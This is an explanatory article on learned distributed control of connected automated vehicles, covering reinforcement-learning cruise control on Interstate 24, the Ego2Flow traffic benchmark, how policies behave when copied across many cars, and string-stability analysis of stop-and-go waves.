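# Learned distributed control of connected automated vehicles: coordination, safety and scale

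## What does it mean for a group of cars to be controlled by learned policies?

Learned distributed control of connected automated vehicles is a research field that draws on traffic engineering and machine learning. It concerns roads where many vehicles drive themselves, at least in part, and each vehicle chooses its own actions using trained software instead of hand-written rules. A *connected automated vehicle* controls at least its own speed and exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or a server. The trained software is called a *policy*. It is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what the vehicle observes into a driving action.

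Developers mostly judge a driving policy by whether a single car, the *ego vehicle*, arrives and whether it hits anything on the way. But one car's braking also affects the cars behind it. In dense traffic, a slight slowdown can grow from driver to driver into a stop-and-go wave, often with no visible cause. The wave travels backwards along the road at about 15 km/h, according to Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. *Ego2Flow* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the traffic that driving policies produce, cites field experiments in which a single controlled car suppressed such waves and others in which commercial cruise control systems amplified them.

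### One car, one tenth of a second

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to test whether learned control could smooth morning rush-hour traffic. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the software. One of these cars makes a simple example because the software controlled only its speed, while a human driver steered.

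The software runs in steps of a tenth of a second. At the start of each step, a small onboard computer holds a short list of numbers. The list contains the car's own speed and the target speeds that a server recommends for this stretch of road and for points 200 metres, 500 metres and one kilometre ahead. It also contains the largest gap the server recommends, a flag for whether there is a vehicle within about 80 metres in front, the current cruise control settings, and recent speeds, accelerations and requests. The team left out the distance to the car in front so that the same controller could run on more types of vehicle.

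The network turns this list into a speed setting and a gap setting for the car's adaptive cruise control, the factory system that holds a set speed and a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead. The gap setting has three positions, corresponding to time gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. (A *time gap* is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, so 30 metres at 20 metres per second is 1.5 seconds.) Before the speed setting reaches the car, ordinary code limits it to at most 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always keeps it between 20 and 73 mph. A car that has been doing 40 mph can therefore receive a setting between 25 and 45 mph. The cruise control, which does measure the distance ahead, calculates an acceleration from the settings, and the engine and brakes carry it out. By then the car has moved almost two metres, and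 the next list of numbers is ready.

Other policies run the same loop with far more input and a different output. An earlier controller by the same team produced an acceleration directly, and the end-to-end policies that Dong and colleagues test work from sensor data, in simulated steps of 0.05 seconds.

### How the network learns

Reinforcement learning has a standard vocabulary for this loop. The *state* is everything that matters about the situation, including the speed and position of every car nearby. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the policy, here a few dozen numbers at most. The *action* is the policy's output. The *reward* is a score that the designers assign to each step in training, which aims to maximize the total over a whole drive. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps (ten seconds) ahead has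 about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

The designers' intentions enter through the reward. For the cars in Tennessee it was, step by step,

reward = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃E − c₄X

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed, v_target the server's recommendation, and E the average fuel consumption, at that instant, of the car and the human-driven cars behind it. X is 1 if the gap to the car in front is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ set the relative weight of each penalty. Most of the formula concerns the car's own conduct. Only E counts what happens to the other cars. In an early version of the controller the fuel term covered the automated car alone, and some of the networks trained that way did save fuel for their own car, but the fuel consumption of the whole group did not improve.

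Jang and colleagues trained their networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO starts with a poor policy, lets it drive in simulation, and records the observations, actions and rewards. It then estimates each action's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse things went than a second, learned function had predicted for that situation. It adjusts the network's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Then it discards the recordings, collects new ones with the adjusted policy, and repeats the process.

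The particular contribution of PPO is a limit on the adjustment. Let R be the probability of an action under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and A its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min( R·A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds R between the two bounds and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose the longest gap setting 10% of the time in some situation, and the choice turned out well. Raising that share to 12% improves the score, and raising it further adds nothing. The limit matters because the recordings describe what happened under the old policy, and they become a poor guide once the new one behaves very differently. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. With ε at 0.2 the average was 0.82. Without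 any limit it was −0.39, worse than not learning at all.

All of this training happens before the car reaches a road. The Tennessee cars carried networks that were already trained, and they did not learn from the traffic there.

### Who decides

Three arrangements go by the name of "controlling a fleet", and people often mix them up.

Under *central control*, one computer gathers the observations of all the cars and picks every car's action. In principle this is the strongest arrangement, since the computer can accept a delay for one car to reduce another's. It is also hard to build, because the computer must choose among so many combinations of actions. With three gap settings per car, a hundred cars have 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, without counting speeds. In the mathematical review *Control of multi-agent systems*, Piccoli (2023) adds that even a central controller may be unable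 to act on every member of a large system, and argues for controls that act on few members and use little information.

Under *distributed control by a shared policy*, each car chooses its own actions using a copy of the same network weights. Two such cars will often act differently, for example because one is behind a braking truck and the other has an open road. Unless the cars have a communication link, none has access to what another observes or is about to do, so identical software does not by itself make a fleet coordinated. The arrangement is attractive because one training run serves any number of cars, but a flaw in the weights is present in every car at once.

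*Distributed control by different policies* occurs when automated cars from several manufacturers share a road and each manufacturer uses its own software. The Tennessee test was a small example, where a group of Toyotas ran a different controller from the Nissans.

That test also shows that real systems can fall between the categories. A central program, the Speed Planner, recommended speeds based on the whole stretch of highway, but each car's network made its own decision, with the recommendation as one input among several. In training, the network lost reward for departing from the recommendation, but no hard rule forbade it.

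### What reaches the car from outside

Where decisions are made is a separate question from what data is used to make them. A distributed policy can run without any connection. In one of the CIRCLES team's earlier simulations of a California freeway, each automated car observed only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them.

Data from a server or from roadside equipment is a modest step up. The Speed Planner used a commercial feed of average traffic speeds for road segments of 500 to 800 metres, with a delay of about three minutes. A stop-and-go wave moving at 15 km/h travels 750 metres in three minutes, so it has moved roughly one segment by the time it appears in the feed. Roadside equipment can be quicker and more local. The entry on *status sharing cooperation* in CCAM Taxonomy, an EU-funded glossary, gives the example of a device at a crosswalk that warns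 nearby vehicles that a pedestrian is approaching.

A car can learn things from other cars' messages that its own sensors miss. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) sorts these messages by content, from notices of a car's presence and hazard warnings, through shared perception, to intended manoeuvres. Intent is the most interesting of these because the receiving car would otherwise have to guess it. For example, a car about to change lanes may not yet show it in its motion. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026) examines this argument for sending plans on a simulated highway. A message affects how the receiving car drives only if that car's policy uses it.

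In joint planning, cars agree on a plan before either one acts. In the protocol of *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026), cars normally broadcast their intentions at least once a second. To coordinate a manoeuvre, two cars exchange a request, a response and a confirmation. Both then report their status every 100 milliseconds until the manoeuvre is complete or a timer runs out.

The engineering body SAE sets out its own scale of cooperation in *J3216_202504 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). Its four classes, from least to most cooperative, are sharing status, sharing intent, seeking agreement, and *prescriptive* cooperation, in which an authorized party directs a vehicle's actions and the vehicle complies. The classes depend on a message's function, not its sender, so the crosswalk warning is in the same class as a car's report of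 its own position. The prescriptive class reintroduces central control. In *CoSafe* (2026), cars send their positions, speeds and planned paths to a roadside unit, which returns a safe path to any car whose plan it flags as unsafe, while the other cars keep deciding for themselves. SAE notes that its scale does not imply that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

### The other drivers

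Most of the cars around an automated car have human drivers. Researchers call this *mixed traffic*, and the share of vehicles under the automated control being studied is the *penetration rate*. Jang and colleagues simulate one automated car followed by 24 human-driven ones, a penetration rate of 4%.

Training a policy in mixed traffic requires simulated human drivers. These usually follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber and colleagues described in their paper on congestion. The model computes a driver's acceleration from the driver's speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and the closing speed Δv.

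dv/dt = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/s)² ]

d = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The first two terms in the bracket describe driving on an open road, where the driver accelerates at up to a, and less as the car approaches the desired speed v₀. The last term represents braking. It compares the desired gap d with the actual gap and, because of the square, grows steeply once the actual gap is smaller than d. The desired gap has a fixed part s₀ for standing traffic, a part vT that keeps a constant time gap, and a part that grows when the driver is closing in on the car ahead.

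| Symbol | Meaning | Treiber and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | desired speed on an empty road | 33 m/s | 35 m/s |
| T | desired time gap | 1.6 s | 1.24 s |
| s₀ | gap in standing traffic | 2 m | 2 m |
| a | maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| δ | how late the acceleration fades | 4 | 4 |

With the values for Tennessee, a driver travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car at the same speed, has a desired gap of 26.8 metres and accelerates at about 0.1 m/s². If the car in front slows to 17 metres per second, the desired gap jumps to 45 metres and the driver brakes at 1.8 m/s². That is a firm response to a small change, and the next driver back has to respond to it. Jang and colleagues chose their values so that simulated traffic would form waves. The line of cars therefore lacks *string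 stability*, the property that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car.

The simplified model covers a single lane, and its drivers respond only to the car directly ahead. In the pure model they never crash, but crashes can occur when a computer simulates it in discrete time steps with different kinds of vehicle. Jang and colleagues therefore added safeguards against crashes, along with random noise and a separate model of lane changes.

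Simulated drivers of this kind make *closed-loop simulation* possible, in which a policy's actions affect other drivers and what the policy observes next. In an open-loop test, a policy sees recorded scenes and the tester compares its choices with what the recorded driver did. The simulator that Jang and colleagues built is only partly closed-loop. The lead car replays a speed record from a real drive on Interstate 24, and all the cars behind it react. The automated cars can therefore change the traffic behind them but not the speed of the lead car.

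A closed loop also lets us measure traffic as a whole. *Throughput* is the number of vehicles that get through per hour. A longer time gap gives a car more room to absorb a wave, but it takes up more road and so lowers throughput. At 30 metres per second, with cars five metres long, a lane can carry about 2,630 cars an hour if everyone keeps a 1.2-second gap, and about 1,660 if they keep a 2.0-second gap. Dong and colleagues also measure *delay*, the time a vehicle loses compared with driving at its free-flow speed, and they include vehicles still waiting to enter the road. Otherwise, a policy could achieve low delay by keeping other vehicles from entering.

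### A policy among its own copies

In training, the other drivers are part of the environment, and the policy learns which actions earn the most reward given how that environment responds. Jang and colleagues used the single-agent form of PPO, with one learning car and a group of simulated human drivers behind it. In evaluation they put eight such groups in a row, so the second automated car followed human drivers who were themselves following an automated car, a situation that never came up in training.

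The central difficulty is that wide deployment changes the traffic for which a policy was trained. Let J(π, p) be the reward that a car collects with policy π when a share p of the cars around it also run π and humans drive the rest. Training on a lone car seeks to maximize J(π, 0). Wide deployment yields J(π, p) for some p well above zero, which training has neither optimized nor measured. PPO's limit on the size of each update does not help, because it restrains changes in the policy, and here the policy stays fixed while its surroundings change.

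How much automated cars affect one another depends on the penetration rate, but the effect starts at low rates. If 4% of cars are automated and scattered at random through traffic, the car directly ahead of an automated car runs the same policy only one time in 25. But the chance that at least one of the 25 cars ahead runs it is 64%, so most of the waves that reach an automated car have already passed through another one. At 30%, the immediate neighbours often run the same policy too, and automated cars begin to react to each other directly.

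For a policy trained among human drivers, meeting other automated cars can be harmless or harmful. If the cars ahead have already damped a traffic wave, the next automated car has an easier job than the one it trained for. But suppose a policy has learned at four-way stops that waiting a moment longer is safe and loses little time, because some human always goes first. If four cars running this policy meet at a junction with no human driver, each may wait for the others, even though the policy is no worse than before.

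One response is to include the copies in training so that the cars learn together. Another is to measure the effect before deployment. Dong and colleagues run every policy both on all the vehicles and on about 30% of them, with a rule-based driver controlling the rest, and score the resulting traffic.

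## What happens when a policy built for one car is copied onto many?

Dong and colleagues ran the most direct test of this in Ego2Flow, a benchmark they published in November 2026. They filled whole streets of simulated traffic with cars driven by policies that developers had mostly tested one car at a time. Two simple scripted drivers produced better traffic, but it is much less certain that copying was the reason.

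### Forty-eight stretches of street

The streets are simulated in CARLA, an open driving simulator that renders 3D scenes and the images a car's cameras would record in them. Dong and colleagues built six maps from data on real roads in Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C., and marked out eight test areas in each. The traffic in an area is set by a list of *requests*, each of which is one vehicle with a set route and a scheduled start time. The list is the same for every policy.

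Four of the eight areas in each city test sustained traffic, where vehicles keep arriving. Two have a bottleneck, where a lane closes or the road beyond the area takes fewer cars, and a queue builds until the restriction ends. In the other two, a lead car that the researchers control separately slows sharply, and they record what happens to a fixed group of cars behind it.

Every scenario has a version in which the policy drives all the vehicles and one in which it drives 30% of them. In the second version, BasicAgent, a scripted driver that comes with CARLA, drives the rest.

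Two of the five tested drivers follow hand-written rules. One is a controller built on the Intelligent Driver Model, and the other is Traffic Manager, CARLA's software for background traffic. The other three are end-to-end networks, which work from sensor data. The network that Dong and colleagues list as LEAD comes from Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), who trained it on 73 hours of driving by a scripted expert in CARLA. UniAD dates from 2023 and is a common point of comparison. Alpamayo, from NVIDIA, adds reasoning in words to its planning.

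### Scoring the traffic

Dong and colleagues take eight measurements, and four of them matter most here.

*Delay* is averaged over all requests. A car that waits 20 seconds for room to enter the road and then drives for a minute at half the free-flow speed has a delay of 50 seconds. A car that never arrives accumulates delay until the observation ends.

*Throughput* counts only trips that follow a legal route. For the score, the researchers use the share of all requests that the traffic completed.

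The *collision rate* is the number of collisions per kilometre driven, counting all vehicles together.

The *peak speed-loss ratio* applies only to the scenarios in which the lead car brakes. For each car behind it, the researchers take the average speed before the lead car brakes and subtract the lowest speed afterwards. They divide the largest of these losses by the lead car's own loss. If the lead car slows from 10 to 7 metres per second and the follower that loses the most speed slows from 10 to 4, the ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 means that at least one follower lost more speed than the lead car.

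The other four measurements are hard braking, the share of following time in which a car is less than 1.5 seconds from hitting the one ahead, the spread of speeds, and estimated energy use.

The formula 1/(1 + x/c) converts each raw value x, except throughput, to a score between 0 and 1. The constant c is the value that scores 0.5, which is 60 seconds for delay, one collision per kilometre, and a speed-loss ratio of 1. Dong and colleagues average each score over the areas and both versions of the scenarios. The total is the unweighted average of the eight resulting scores, multiplied by 100.

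The formula also works in reverse, so the published scores give rough values in ordinary units.

| Driver | Total score | Delay per request | Requests completed | Collisions per km | Peak speed-loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 71.8 | 20 s | 89% | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Traffic Manager | 64.6 | 25 s | 81% | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| LEAD | 54.2 | 46 s | 56% | 0.20 | 5.5 |
| UniAD | 49.2 | 64 s | 33% | 0.30 | 3.2 |
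| Alpamayo | 37.5 | 72 s | 34% | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The total score depends on the choice of weights and constants, but the Intelligent Driver Model ranks above LEAD, the best of the learned policies, whatever the choice, because it does better on all eight measurements. About three quarters of the 17.6-point gap comes from the speed-loss ratio, hard braking and throughput. The two are close on collisions and energy use.

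All three learned policies spend less time dangerously close to the car ahead than Traffic Manager does. UniAD also has the most even speeds of the five drivers, but this is probably a by-product of slow traffic, since two thirds of its requests never finish.

### Reading the braking result

The Intelligent Driver Model scores 0.52 on the benchmark's speed-loss measure. This means the worst-hit car behind the leader loses about 0.9 times as much speed as the leader, so the disturbance stays about the same size. The learned policies score between 0.15 and 0.24. Taken literally, those scores mean the worst-hit car loses three to five times as much speed as the leader.

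The conversion is approximate because Dong and colleagues averaged scores rather than ratios, which makes the converted ratio too low. For example, two runs with ratios of 1 and 9 score 0.5 and 0.1. The average score of 0.3 converts to a ratio of 2.3, but the two ratios average 5. Failed runs score zero, which pushes the converted ratio up, but few runs failed. LEAD's failure rate corresponds to one run in 96 and Alpamayo's to two. Even if all of these were braking runs, excluding them would lower LEAD's ratio only from 5.5 to 5.3 and Alpamayo's from 4.3 to 3.9. The gap between learned and scripted drivers is far too wide for the averaging to explain.

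A bigger worry is that the ratio uses the largest speed loss among the followers, whatever caused it. A car that stops because its policy misjudged a parked van counts the same as one that stops because of the wave. The divisor, the lead car's speed loss, can also be small. A follower travelling at 40 km/h (11 metres per second) can lose no more than that, so a ratio of 5.5 is possible only if the lead car lost 2 metres per second or less. Either some followers came to a complete stop behind a modest slowdown, or the lead car was itself in slow traffic and had little speed to lose. Dong and colleagues discard a braking run only if the lead car lost less than 0.2 metres per second.

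The scores could mean that the learned policies amplify braking several times over, or that they stop erratically for other reasons. The difference hardly matters to the drivers behind, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to fix the policy, because amplification comes from how cars respond to each other and can happen even when no car makes a mistake.

### Weak drivers or a bad crowd?

Dong and colleagues contrast LEAD's result with its strong performance on Bench2Drive, where the policy drives a single car. They suggest that good individual driving does not necessarily produce good traffic. Nguyen and colleagues report that LEAD's driving score on Bench2Drive is 95 out of 100. This score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction.

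But Bench2Drive is an easy test by the standards of the field. Its 220 routes are about 150 metres long and lie in towns used to train the policy. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a single car on routes averaging 12 kilometres in a town they had withheld from training. The distance-adjusted score there was 4.04, and it rose to 14.65 when they allowed training in that town. UniAD scored 0.00 even with such training, and covered 1.4% of its routes on average. Ego2Flow's six cities are also new to LEAD, so LEAD might have driven badly there even without copies of itself around it.

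The scripted drivers also have the advantage of reading positions and speeds directly from the simulator, while the networks have to infer them from sensors. In another single-car comparison, on the withheld town, a scripted expert that read the simulator's state scored 58.5 and LEAD scored 4.04. That gap is wide enough that one would expect both scripted drivers to lead the Ego2Flow table regardless of how copying affects performance.

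Simulated images could also make the networks drive worse. To check their maps, Dong and colleagues gave real camera recordings and rendered versions of the same scenes to a driving model that was not among the five they ranked. The model's planned paths for the two versions differed by 0.8 metres on average over five seconds and by 2.1 metres at the end. For comparison, the usual settings of the Intelligent Driver Model leave a gap of two metres between stopped cars. Simulated images are less likely to have handicapped LEAD, because it was trained on images from CARLA.

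The published table also averages the two versions of each scenario, one in which the policy drives every car and one in which it drives 30% of them. If copying does harm, the policy should do worse in the first version, but the averages don't allow that comparison. In the simulations in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026), a higher share of automated cars reduced traffic flow at low speeds and increased it at medium and high speeds. The effect also depended on whether the automated cars travelled in clusters. Results from two settings can therefore change in opposite directions, and averaging them would hide most of the change.

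None of this clears copying of blame. There are at least two ways in which it could make traffic worse than single-car tests suggest.

One effect is that more cars give the same fault more chances to occur. Suppose a policy freezes on one trip in fifty. A tester who runs one car at a time will see it finish 98% of trips. On a single-lane street with fifty such cars, the chance that at least one freezes is 64% if they freeze independently, and every car behind it is stuck as well.

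Copying a policy onto many cars also produces situations that are missing from the training data. LEAD learned by imitating an expert, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between the two to accumulating errors and to LEAD's inability to recover after leaving the route. A street full of such cars contains many vehicles in odd positions, which the expert's demonstrations rarely included. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, says that end-to-end planners need closed-loop training before they can serve as road users that react to others.

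Late reactions may help explain the braking result. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict, from a driving network's internal activity, where it expects the surrounding cars to be. In simulated collisions, the signal for the car about to be hit became strong only in the last second. A car that reacts late has to brake harder, which makes it more difficult for the driver behind to respond safely. These networks received the positions of other vehicles directly, so better sensors would not have helped them. They are different networks from the ones in Ego2Flow, but hard braking is also responsible for much of LEAD's shortfall, at roughly six events per kilometre against one for the Intelligent Driver Model.

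### Copies with perfect information

There are few direct tests outside Ego2Flow, and the clearest one found that copying did no harm. In *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026) trained a policy for a much narrower job, following the car ahead in a single lane. Training used one follower and one leader at a time, with 938 recordings of real drivers on Interstate 80 in California. The policy received exact values of the car's speed, the gap, the closing speed and a target time gap, and it output an acceleration.

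The researchers then simulated a line of traffic made of copies of the policy. The lead car varied its speed between standstill and 90 km/h. The first copy followed the lead car, the second followed the trajectory the first had produced, and so on through 100 trajectories. In further runs, they replaced some of the copies with human drivers simulated by the Intelligent Driver Model and estimated how many vehicles an hour the lane could carry.

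| Share of cars running the policy | Lane capacity (vehicles per hour) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,596 | – |
| 25% | 1,609 | +0.8% |
| 50% | 1,614 | +1.1% |
| 75% | 1,632 | +2.3% |
| 100% | 1,716 | +7.5% |

Of the 120 extra vehicles an hour, 84 come from the last step, when the final quarter of simulated human drivers are removed. Kumar and colleagues attribute the small gains before that to the remaining human drivers. If other policies behave similarly, results at 30% and 100% automated vehicles describe quite different traffic, which is another reason not to average them.

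The gain is little evidence of stability, because shorter gaps alone raise capacity. When 60% of the copies had a target gap of one second and the rest longer ones, capacity was 1,773. When 60% had a target of two seconds and the rest shorter ones, it was 1,508. That difference is more than twice the gain from replacing every human driver, so keeping slightly shorter gaps than the simulated humans could account for all of the 7.5%. The researchers also measured flow only where traffic moved at a nearly steady speed, which leaves out passing waves. Capacity figures don't measure whether braking grew from the first car to the last, but the researchers could have checked this in their 100 trajectories.

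Kumar and colleagues point out that all their results depend on a single lead-car trajectory. Still, their experiment removes most of the handicaps that affect the networks in Ego2Flow. With exact inputs, one lane and one task, a lane of cars driven by a hundred copies of a single-car policy carried slightly more traffic than one with simulated human drivers.

Some recent work trains one policy in many cars at once but reports mainly on how a single car drives. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) trained a camera-based policy by having it control every vehicle in a simulator, then evaluated it on benchmarks that score one car's driving. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy that also drove up to ten of the surrounding cars during training scored about the same on average as one that trained as the only learner. Cooperative benchmarks such as *MDrive* (Coscoy,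 Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put several learned cars on the road together, but they examine what the cars gain by communicating.

### What a clean test would need

The simplest improvement is to compare each policy with itself at different shares of the cars. A test could keep the requests, routes and signals of one Ego2Flow scenario and let the policy drive one car, then 5% of them, then 30%, then all, with the same scripted driver in the remaining cars. Poor sensors, rendered images and unfamiliar streets would handicap the policy equally at every share. Dong and colleagues already have results at two shares for every policy and could start by publishing them separately.

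A test of copying has to keep the number of cars constant, because policies can drive worse on an empty road. Jeon and colleagues removed vehicles at random from 10,000 recorded scenes. When no other cars remained, the policies drove off the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, although the task had become easier. This is probably because their training scenes nearly always contained other traffic. A test that began with one car alone and added copies would mix this effect with the effect of copying. Each copy should therefore replace a scripted car, and the copies should be in the same positions for every policy, because how they are clustered affects the results.

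Even then, the curve could fall simply because the policy drives worse than the script it replaces, so that traffic deteriorates as its share rises, regardless of any effect from copying. To separate the two explanations, one could fill the other cars with a different learned policy of about the same single-car ability. If a car does worse among its own copies than among these cars, the sameness is causing the problem, as with the four identical cars stuck at a junction. If it does equally badly in both settings, the policy's driving needs to improve.

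The braking scenarios need a control run in which the lead car does not brake. Subtracting the speed that followers lose in that run would leave the loss caused by the leader's braking. The researchers should also report each car's speed loss in order down the line, because a growing wave produces losses that increase from car to car, while an erratic stop produces one large loss at an arbitrary place and a queue behind it.

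A further experiment is needed to separate the effect of sensors, one in which the scripted drivers also rely on them. One could run the Intelligent Driver Model on gaps and speeds estimated from the rendered camera images and measure how much of its 17.6-point lead over LEAD remains.

All of this multiplies the number of runs. The failure rates suggest that each scenario and version is currently run once, which gives 24 braking runs per policy. That is not many when traffic can jam by chance. Rendering images for every car is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Rowe and colleagues' simulator, which draws vehicles as plain boxes, reaches about 50,000 car-steps a second on one graphics processor. At Ego2Flow's step length of 0.05 seconds, ten minutes of traffic with 100 cars is 1.2 million car-steps, or about 24 seconds of computing. Large driving networks would slow this down considerably,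 and policies built for realistic images would need to be adapted to the simpler ones.

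## Why can a line of individually safe cars make traffic unstable?

In 2008, researchers from several Japanese universities put 22 cars on a circular single-lane track, 230 metres round with no bottleneck, and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but then a wave formed and moved backwards through the cars (*Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, Plus magazine, 2008). Some cars almost stopped, and others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front.

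On a circular track every driver follows another, so a disturbance that grows slightly from one driver to the next comes back around larger. Such a disturbance can start without an unusually bad driver. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) fitted a simulated driver to each of the 22 cars and averaged the results. A ring of nearly identical copies of that average driver reproduced most of what researchers had observed in a later Japanese experiment that varied the number of cars.

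Similar waves form on motorways. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) notes that some keep their shape for tens of kilometres. Cars can leave such a wave at a rate up to 25% below the road's capacity, so the wave reduces throughput as well as comfort.

### Stable alone, unstable in a line

A following car is *locally stable* if it returns to its proper gap after a small disturbance while its leader holds a constant speed. String stability is a separate property, which a locally stable car can lack. In a line, the leader's speed varies because the leader is correcting for the car ahead of it.

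Suppose the leader slows from 10 to 9 metres per second and stays there. A typical driver following it needs about 1.3 metres less gap at the lower speed. The gap shrinks while the follower is still going faster than the leader. If the follower reacts so slowly that the gap shrinks by more than 1.3 metres, it has to drive below 9 metres per second for a while to open the gap again. Everyone has driven safely and the follower ends up at the right speed and distance, but the next driver back faces a larger drop in speed than the follower did.

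To find out when this happens, write the follower's acceleration as a function f(s, v, r) of the gap s, its own speed v, and the leader's speed minus its own, r. (The Intelligent Driver Model has this form, with r equal to minus the closing speed.) In steady traffic all cars drive at the same speed, and the gap is the one at which f is zero. For small deviations from that state, only the slopes of f matter:

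- f_s, the extra acceleration per metre of extra gap, which is positive
- f_v, the extra acceleration per unit of extra own speed, which is negative
- f_r, the extra acceleration per unit by which the leader is faster, which is positive

Let y be the deviation in the gap, u in the follower's speed and w in the leader's speed. Then

du/dt = f_s·y + f_v·u + f_r·(w − u)

dy/dt = w − u

Now let the leader's speed swing up and down in a regular wave with period P, and write ω = 2π/P. For such a wave, taking a rate of change amounts to multiplying by iω, where i is the square root of −1. The second equation gives y = (w − u)/(iω). Putting this into the first and collecting terms gives the *transfer function* from one car to the next:

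G = u/w = (f_s + iω·f_r) / (f_s − ω² + iω·(f_r − f_v))

The size of G is the follower's speed swing divided by the leader's. Its square is

|G|² = (f_s² + ω²f_r²) / ((f_s − ω²)² + ω²(f_r − f_v)²)

A wave shrinks from car to car if the denominator is larger than the numerator. Subtracting one from the other leaves

ω² · (ω² + f_v² − 2·f_r·f_v − 2·f_s)

The ω² inside the bracket always helps, and it helps least for slow waves, where it is close to zero. For no wave of any period to grow, the rest of the bracket must therefore not be negative:

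f_v² − 2·f_r·f_v − 2·f_s ≥ 0

*Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Wang and Li, 2018) gives the same condition in other symbols for cars on a ring road. Since f_v is negative, the first two terms are positive. They come from the driver's reactions to speed, which make traffic more stable, while the reaction to the gap makes it less stable. Local stability is much easier to achieve because it only requires f_s and f_r − f_v to be positive.

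The condition also explains why cruise control systems keep a time gap. A car that tried to hold a fixed distance at every speed would react only to the gap and the difference in speed. Its f_v would be zero, the left side of the condition would be −2·f_s, and the line would be unstable however good the cars' sensors were. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, trace this result to studies from the 1990s. They also give a rule of thumb that, for a driver who ignores the leader's speed, the time gap must be at least twice the time over which the driver corrects the car's own speed.

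### The Tennessee drivers in slow traffic

The simulated human drivers that Jang and colleagues used for the Tennessee project make a good worked example. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h) their gap in steady traffic is about 14.4 metres. The slopes of the Intelligent Driver Model there are f_s = 0.179, f_v = −0.226 and f_r = 0.556. The condition gives

0.051 + 0.251 − 0.358 ≈ −0.055

so the line is unstable. Waves with a period longer than about 27 seconds grow, and shorter ones die out. The worst period is near 40 seconds, where each car enlarges the wave by about 1%. If one of these drivers follows a leader who slows from 10 to 9 metres per second, the driver's speed bottoms out only about 3 centimetres per second below the leader's. No one in either car would notice.

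The growth compounds from car to car, so a wave at the worst period is 1.26 times as large after 24 cars and 2.6 times as large after 100. A speed swing of 1 metre per second would grow large enough to bring traffic to a halt after about 240 cars, or 4.7 kilometres of one lane. The calculation no longer applies beyond that point, because a car's speed can't fall below zero. The condition predicts whether a small wave grows but not how large it finally becomes.

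The same drivers behave quite differently at other speeds.

| Speed | Gap in steady traffic | Condition | Worst period | Growth per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 8.2 m | −0.092 | 30 s | 1.0% |
| 10 m/s | 14.4 m | −0.055 | 40 s | 1.0% |
| 15 m/s | 21.0 m | −0.028 | 56 s | 0.5% |
| 20 m/s | 28.4 m | about 0 | – | about 0 |
| 25 m/s | 38.4 m | +0.030 | – | none |

A test at motorway speed would find nothing wrong with these cars. Other sets of values also produce growth of this size. With *NOVA*, a car-following formula that a search program derived from data, waves with a 90-second period grow by 0.65% per car, or by a factor of 1.14 over 20 cars (*NOVA*, 2026).

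Either of two simple changes would stabilize the line at 10 metres per second. One is to raise the time gap from 1.24 to about 2.1 seconds, but with five-metre cars this cuts the flow from about 1,850 to 1,280 cars an hour. The other is to keep the time gap and react more strongly, which in the model means raising the maximum acceleration a from 1.3 to about 1.7 m/s². Human drivers are unlikely to make either change if asked.

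The remaining option is to let a few automated cars undo the growth, and this has worked in field experiments with a single controlled car. *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles* (2025) uses the term *head-to-tail string stability* for a line in which no wave is larger at the end than at the start, even if it grows in between. With one controlled car per 24 human drivers, that car must shrink a 40-second wave to about 0.79 of its size to offset the 1.26-fold growth across the human drivers. For a 90-second wave, 0.92 is enough.

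The controlled car needs room to reduce a speed swing. If the leader's speed swings by 5 metres per second either way in a 40-second cycle, a car that cuts the swing to 0.79 of its size must let its gap vary by at least 6.6 metres either way. A car that follows as closely as the driver ahead of it allows doesn't have this room.

### Cruise control on the road

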